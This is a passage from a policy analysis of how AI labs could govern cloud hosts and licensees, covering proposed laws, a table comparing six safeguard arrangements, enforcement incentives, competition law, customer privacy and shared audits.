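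Congress had been slow to act on any of these arrangements. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had left committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

The newest proposal is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). It outlines legislation under five headings: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. None of these headings mentions hosts, resellers or licensees.

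Some arrangements made for labs could still affect their partners. For example, an evaluator embedded at OpenAI, with access like an employee's, could presumably read the Microsoft contract and ask whether anyone had checked Azure's filters. That would be a large improvement on relying on press releases. But watching Microsoft tune the model would require an evaluator at Microsoft too.

Suppose a legal speed limit made OpenAI wait before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. If Microsoft had a right to use the same model for its own research, it could start immediately unless the limit applied to Microsoft too. A well-written law would probably cover Microsoft as a developer because it trains large models, but the drafters would need to consider models a company licenses as well as those it builds.

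### The six arrangements in four situations

The table rates how well each arrangement would address problems that have occurred or that the contracts make possible. A "strong" rating holds only if someone enforces the arrangement.

| | The partner releases a model without approval | The partner sells it for a use the lab forbids | The host steals the weights | The partner has a licence to a model the lab withholds |
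|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition in the lab's framework | Partial: the lab can check the partner's release process, but only before delivery | Partial: only if the check covers forbidden uses | Partial: the lab can refuse a host with weak protections | Weak for existing licences, strong for new ones |
| Contract terms | Partial: the lab can suspend the model once it finds out | Strong, if the contract lists the uses | Weak: a company willing to steal would also break a contract | Strong, if the terms override the licence |
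| Joint board | Strong, unless both chief executives bypass it | Weak: it reviews models, not customers | None | Strong, if the veto covers the model |
| Partner's framework | Partial: the partner must test the model but judges itself | Weak: the partner decides which uses to allow | None | Partial: the partner must test the model before releasing it |
| Lab's technical control | Strong, if the partner can't run the model without the lab | Partial: the lab may not see enough to recognise the use | Partial: depends mostly on who controls the keys | None, if the licence includes usable weights |
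| Law on release | Strong, if the penalties are large enough | None, unless the law bans the use too | Partial: auditors can inspect the host | Strong: the duties apply whatever the licence allows |

No arrangement gives strong protection against a host stealing the model. The best available combination is probably keys that the lab controls and an auditor who can inspect the machines, but even that depends on hardware the host may have designed.

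The joint board's rating for unapproved releases applies to a board with a veto and direct access to the directors, which no company is known to have tried. The rating may look generous because Microsoft and OpenAI's joint process in 2022 did not stop the India test, but that process is not known to have had both.

A safety law also would not restrict the Pentagon's use of GPT-4 through Azure. This is not necessarily a flaw, because OpenAI's ban on military use was a company's choice about its customers, and a government is unlikely to enforce such a choice against its own armed forces. A lab that wants its partners to apply such a ban needs to put it in their contracts.

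### When the lab depends on the partner

Most of these arrangements assume that a lab can say no to a company that supplies its computers and owns part of its business, as Microsoft does with OpenAI.

The lab also loses money when it enforces its terms. Suppose a lab earns €200 million a month through one cloud and finds that the cloud's monitoring has failed. Suspending the model there for two weeks would cost the lab about €100 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about a hundredth of that, so the fine alone gives the lab no reason to act. Under the EU's AI Act, a lab with €30 billion in turnover could owe up to €900 million, so the suspension would be worth its cost if it removed more than an 11% chance of the maximum fine (100 ÷ 900). The revenue figure is invented, and the calculation leaves out harm to other people, but it shows that the size of the penalty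 can determine whether a lab has a financial reason to enforce its terms.

A large penalty can also help a lab negotiate with its partners. For example, if OpenAI asks Microsoft for better monitoring, Microsoft can offer a discount on computing instead. OpenAI would have much less room to accept that offer if delivering the model without the monitoring were illegal.

A lab has the most bargaining power just before it delivers a model that the partner badly wants, as Anthropic probably did when it got AWS to store and review traffic for Claude Fable. It has the least when it needs money or data centres quickly. Labs should therefore ask for audit and suspension rights when they first negotiate a licence, even if their models seem harmless at the time, because those rights will be harder to get later.

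A lab with several cloud partners can also move a model's customers to another cloud, but this takes time, and the other cloud may be short of chips. An auditor with its own power to suspend a model is a better protection, since the lab's managers wouldn't have to choose between safety and their largest supplier. The auditor must not depend on the lab or the cloud partner. Anthropic already bars outside reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in Anthropic, and an auditor of Bedrock should have no financial interest in Amazon either.

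### Competition law

Labs could strengthen their position by agreeing to demand the same terms from every cloud company. But if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly refused to supply a cloud that rejected the terms, a competition authority might well call it a boycott. Google would also be setting conditions for rivals of its own cloud business. The legal risk would be lower if an independent standards body published the terms and each lab decided separately whether to use them, and lower still if the law required them.

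A joint release board has a similar problem, because its members learn when a competitor plans to launch and what the product can do. The companies could limit this by sending safety staff who have no role in pricing or sales, and by sharing test results without launch plans.

Competition law could also help. Heim and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into partnerships between AI labs and cloud companies in January 2024, and they suggest that antitrust law might limit the partnerships with the strongest incentives to collude. A lab would find it easier to suspend a cloud host if none of its hosts were shareholders. But the lab might also have less money, including for safety work, which is a serious drawback to breaking up partnerships to get honest audits.

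They expect their proposals to have little effect on competition, since these would cover only a few large cloud companies and customers with very large workloads. That seems right for hosting, but rules for managed services could affect smaller clouds more. An annual audit that would be a small burden for Amazon might lead a small company to stop offering dangerous models, which some regulators might welcome.

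### Customers' privacy

Under the notice term in the model clause, the partner tells the lab about a suspension without revealing the customer's prompts. If a serious investigation requires the prompts, the partner could give them to the auditor or the police under the usual legal rules.

Heim and colleagues similarly suggest that cloud companies report a customer to the state only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They also point out that billing and basic technical data can reveal whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing it uses, without exposing any content. This works much better for detecting a secret training run than for detecting misuse, because a criminal and a security engineer who each send Claude 50 questions about a login system would have almost identical bills.

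They also suggest that cloud companies share information, in a form that protects privacy, to catch developers who split a training run among several providers. Something similar might help catch a user who spreads suspicious requests across Anthropic's own service, Bedrock and Google Cloud. The companies could compare scrambled identifiers for flagged accounts and reveal a name only when the same identifier appeared on two lists. The scheme would need an appeals process, because several companies could still investigate an innocent customer at once.

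### Repeated tests and shared blame

If five labs each audited the same three cloud companies every year, the companies would undergo 15 largely overlapping audits. One shared audit of each company would reduce that to three, with a short supplement for anything unusual in a lab's safeguards. European banks have already pooled audits of a cloud company.

Testing a model's abilities twice is harder to justify when the weights are identical, though the Dugway case shows that repeating tests is sometimes worthwhile. For the most dangerous models, it may be worth having the partner repeat a small random sample of the lab's tests, and the full set only if the results differ from the lab's.

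Shared duties can also leave each company assuming that the other has done the work. When the UK government asked about safety practices in 2023, neither Microsoft's answers nor OpenAI's gave a full account of how Microsoft deployed OpenAI's models, and Microsoft advised reading the two together.

The best remedy is to assign each duty to the company that can carry it out. The lab would be responsible for testing the model it delivered, and whoever ran the filters and monitoring would be responsible for those. A company that tuned the model would be responsible for the tuned version, however little computing it had used. The lab should also remain responsible for choosing its partners carefully, or it could escape its current duties by signing a contract with a partner such as Amazon. Both companies will still contribute to some failures, such as an attack that succeeds partly because the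 model's refusals are weak and partly because a filter is slow. A regulator could hold both responsible for those failures and let them decide how to split the cost.
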